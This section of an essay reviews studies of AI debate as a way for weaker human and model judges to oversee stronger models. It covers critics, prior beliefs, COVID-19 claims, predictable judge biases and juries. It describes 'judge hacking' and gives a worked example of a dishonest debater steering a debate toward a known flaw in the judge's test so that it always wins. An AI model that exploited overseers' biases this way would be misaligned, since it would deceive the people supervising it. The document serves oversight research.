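A judge can have all the evidence and still not know what it shows. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied this situation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their programming problems and visual puzzles, the critic was a copy of the model that had proposed the solution, and a weaker model judged. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. For a sample of the judge's correct verdicts, it also shows how often the judge had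 done its own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the judge could solve alone | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checked for itself, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | 14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
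| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

The critic helped only in the three pairings where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In those, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's own. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, so the judge had little to gain from its critiques.

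The two judges that gained nothing also checked less once they had a critic. They summarised the critic's objection as if it were testimony, instead of testing it against the problem.

A judge doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight on its own, but its critic could point to a place where the proposed rule gave the wrong pattern, and checking that is easier than finding the right rule. In the three successful pairings, the critic led judges to accept wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before.

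Elasky and colleagues had only five pairings, so they present this as a well-supported hypothesis. In both failures the critic lacked an advantage and the judge stopped checking, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered. The successful pairings also used the most capable models. The gain on code fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 when the judge had simpler instructions.

### Quotations, expert claims and fluency

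Judging is easiest when the judge can verify quotations. He may still misread a passage that a debater has taken out of context, but he knows that the words are in the source, and an opponent can show him the surrounding text. Better debaters find better passages, so their skill can make his verdicts more accurate.

Experts usually disagree about what the evidence means, and a judge needs some knowledge of the field to assess such a disagreement. In the Rootclaim debate, for example, Miller pointed out that the Wuhan laboratory had listed no suitable parent virus. The judges had to estimate how complete such lists usually are to weigh this point, and their figures differed by a factor of 50. A debater could have helped the judges by finding out how often laboratories publish late.

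A judge who cannot look up a claim or estimate how plausible it is can rely only on the debaters' fluency. The truth advantage in the rating model is then close to zero, and the verdict provides almost no evidence about the facts.

The same judge can do all of these in one debate, depending on the claim, and may not notice the difference. Model judges have a similar problem. In a post about their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues remark that convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the task. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a model's verdict on an answer it is shown need not reflect whether the answer is right.

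### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Judges also have their own opinions. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the ideal judge as someone who has no prior leaning and doesn't know which side the AI system under examination favours. Few real judges are like that, so Carro and colleagues (2026) measured what people believed before and after a debate.

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, covering ten developments in science and technology that many people know little about. Each participant first chose between two general beliefs, for example that people have or haven't built reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of participants who chose correctly and incorrectly. Participants then chose between two specific statements, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or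 only paid for research into them. After reading a debate, they chose again.

Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. In the debate about supersonic flight, one side cited Concorde and the other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Participants who remembered Concorde could settle this, but the rest had to choose between two confident assertions because the researchers had asked participants not to look anything up.

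There were five experiments with 507 participants in all. One used consultancy, two used debate, and in two more the participants discussed the debate before giving a final answer. These are the results for consultancy and for the debate experiment that asked the same question before and after:

| Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, 47 who began with the true general belief | 61.7% | 70.2% |
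| Debate, 45 who began with the false general belief | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Consultancy, all 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |

After the debates, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and only four switched the other way (p = .028). After consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73%, a larger increase than debate produced, even though their answers were no more accurate overall.

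The debates clearly corrected some mistakes, but the verdicts were weak evidence. Random guessing would get at least 53 of 92 questions right about 9% of the time, and that accuracy, 57.6%, gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.36. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve, and the difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

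In the other debate experiment, 89 people answered a different question on the same topic afterwards. Their accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the plausible range for the final figure is 49% to 67%, so there may have been no benefit.

Starting beliefs made a large difference. The gap between 70.2% and 44.4% equals about 190 rating points, nearly as much as the truth advantage of the strongest debaters on the reading task. Some of the gap may exist because people who start with a true belief probably know more about the subject. The groups were also small, and neither group's improvement was statistically significant on its own.

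If these figures are roughly right, a vote against the judge's belief is better evidence of the truth than a vote that agrees with it. A judge who already believes A votes for A 70.2% of the time when A is true and 55.6% of the time when it is false, a likelihood ratio of 1.26. A judge who believes A is false votes for A 44.4% of the time when it is true and 29.8% of the time when it is false, a ratio of 1.49.

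Confident answers were also right more often. In the pooled results from debate and discussion, 61% of all answers were right after the debate, compared with 75% of those given with at least 85% confidence. Only 28% of answers were that confident.

### Mainstream and sceptical judges of COVID-19 claims

People may hold on harder to beliefs about subjects they care about. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Both groups judged claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Copies of GPT-4o argued both sides with sources to cite, and the judges could question them.

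Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Debate helped the sceptics about as much as the other group, raising accuracy by about seven points in each.

But the sceptics had begun with 62.0% of the claims right, and the mainstream group with 64.2%. A person's general outlook evidently did little to predict whether they got a specific claim right. This makes the experiment a milder test of false beliefs than Carro and colleagues' study, in which the two groups began 42 points apart.

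Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges, mostly because consultants misled them so often. Mainstream judges gave up a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. Among sceptics, the advantage was 4.7 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

Confident mistakes were harder to correct. Debate changed 61.5% of wrong answers that the judge held with little confidence, but only 33.3% of those held with strong confidence. Judges and viewers of a debate like Rootclaim's may have held their opinions for years, and those opinions could be more like the judge's confident answers.

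### Model judges

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to language models. Without any instructions about what to believe, the models did as follows.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
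| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

Claude Sonnet 4's decline narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it may be due to chance. The sharp drop for Gemma, a much smaller model, is almost certainly not. Most of these models could already answer the questions from their training data, so a debate could add little and could lead them to abandon correct answers. The story was new to Khan and colleagues' model judges, so a debate could help them much more.

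Carro and colleagues created judges with false beliefs by writing the beliefs into the models' instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 became more accurate after debates if its assigned belief was true (91.4% to 93.4%) and less accurate if it was false (13.1% to 8.1%). Neither change was significant, but GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern more strongly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief instead rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to abandon it if the arguments were strong enough. A model that stayed wrong may just have been following the first instruction.

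The same model wrote both sides of every debate, so differences between judges can't come from differences in the debaters' skill, but the effect of that skill remains untested.

### Errors that a debater can predict

Many of the mistakes judges make are predictable, so a debater could plan around them. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judicial decisions, lists experiments in which jurors and professional judges showed confirmation bias, hindsight bias and anchoring, where a number mentioned early pulls later estimates towards it. Anchoring would be a particular risk in a debate like Rootclaim's, where both sides gave the judges numbers.

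*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports predictable errors in model judges. The smallest model reversed its verdict in 32% of cases when two answers swapped places. Stronger models did so in 12% to 15% of cases, which a debater could still exploit.

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list biased judgement and limited expertise among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. In a separate paper from 2026, Voudouris, Witte and Akata discuss "judge hacking," in which a debater learns to exploit the judge's biases. According to Carro and colleagues, that paper argues that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, so good average accuracy isn't enough and a debate has to withstand the worst claim a debater can steer it towards.

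In the debate about counting primes, one predictable error in the judge's test can let a dishonest debater win every time. Suppose the test is right about every number except 91, which is 7 × 13 but passes as prime. The dishonest debater claims one prime too many below a billion, and at each step puts the extra one in the part of the range that contains 91. The honest opponent correctly disputes that part each time. After about thirty steps they reach 91 itself, and the test accepts it as prime, so the judge rules for the dishonest debater.

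Stronger debaters make this problem worse if they are better at finding such errors. More judges with the same test would all accept 91, but a judge with a different test would reject it, which is why Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest diverse juries.

### Adding judges

Carro and colleagues tested juries in several ways and got their best result for people from voting. These juries never met. The researchers formed them after the experiments by sorting 216 participants from three of the studies into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. A majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident people raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3% (p = .028 for both before-to-after improvements).

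Most of this gain came from the debates rather than the voting. In the three experiments that supplied the groups, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate. If three such people make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 63% of the time, almost exactly the accuracy of the plain vote. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in a net two more groups out of 72.

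In the experiment where people discussed the debate with one another, their accuracy didn't improve. It was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after, while average confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

Discussion did more harm when the judges were identical models. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, a judge in the minority often switched to the majority's side, and did so more often when the minority was right than when it was wrong.

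| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Mistaken minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The difference between uniform and varied panels was statistically clear only with seven judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of the varied seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those panels varied in both their models and their invented personal backgrounds, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. When the researchers required three copies of one model to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

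Carro and colleagues suggest that the results from the uniform panels may count against the idea that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. That conclusion seems too strong, because these judges were defending beliefs that the researchers had written into their instructions.

More judges add little when they make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, the average vote of n judges is about as reliable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* puts ρ at 0.66 to 0.97 for panels of copies of one model. At 0.7, seven judges are about as reliable as 1.35 independent ones. Mixing models from different developers didn't make the errors independent either. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested how well small models judge whether answers are correct, the best panel of three beat the best single judge by 0.06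 percentage points. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) reports that a majority of five judges did no better than the best one. None of these three measurements involved debates, where judges have one more reason to make the same mistake because they all read the same transcript.

Nobody has measured the correlation for human judges of a debate like Rootclaim's. If it were 0.5, the two judges would be equivalent to 1.33 independent ones, seven would be equivalent to 1.75, and no panel would be equivalent to more than two. An observer would therefore have learned fairly little from the verdicts of five more scientists who watched the same videos.

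It would probably be more useful to choose a few judges who start with opposite beliefs and know different fields, and to have them vote before they talk. Under Rootclaim's rules, each judge already decides alone. A larger panel could also divide up the research. One judge might have spent the hundred hours on how respiratory outbreaks begin in crowded places, and produced the estimate for the market that neither Miller nor Wilf had established.
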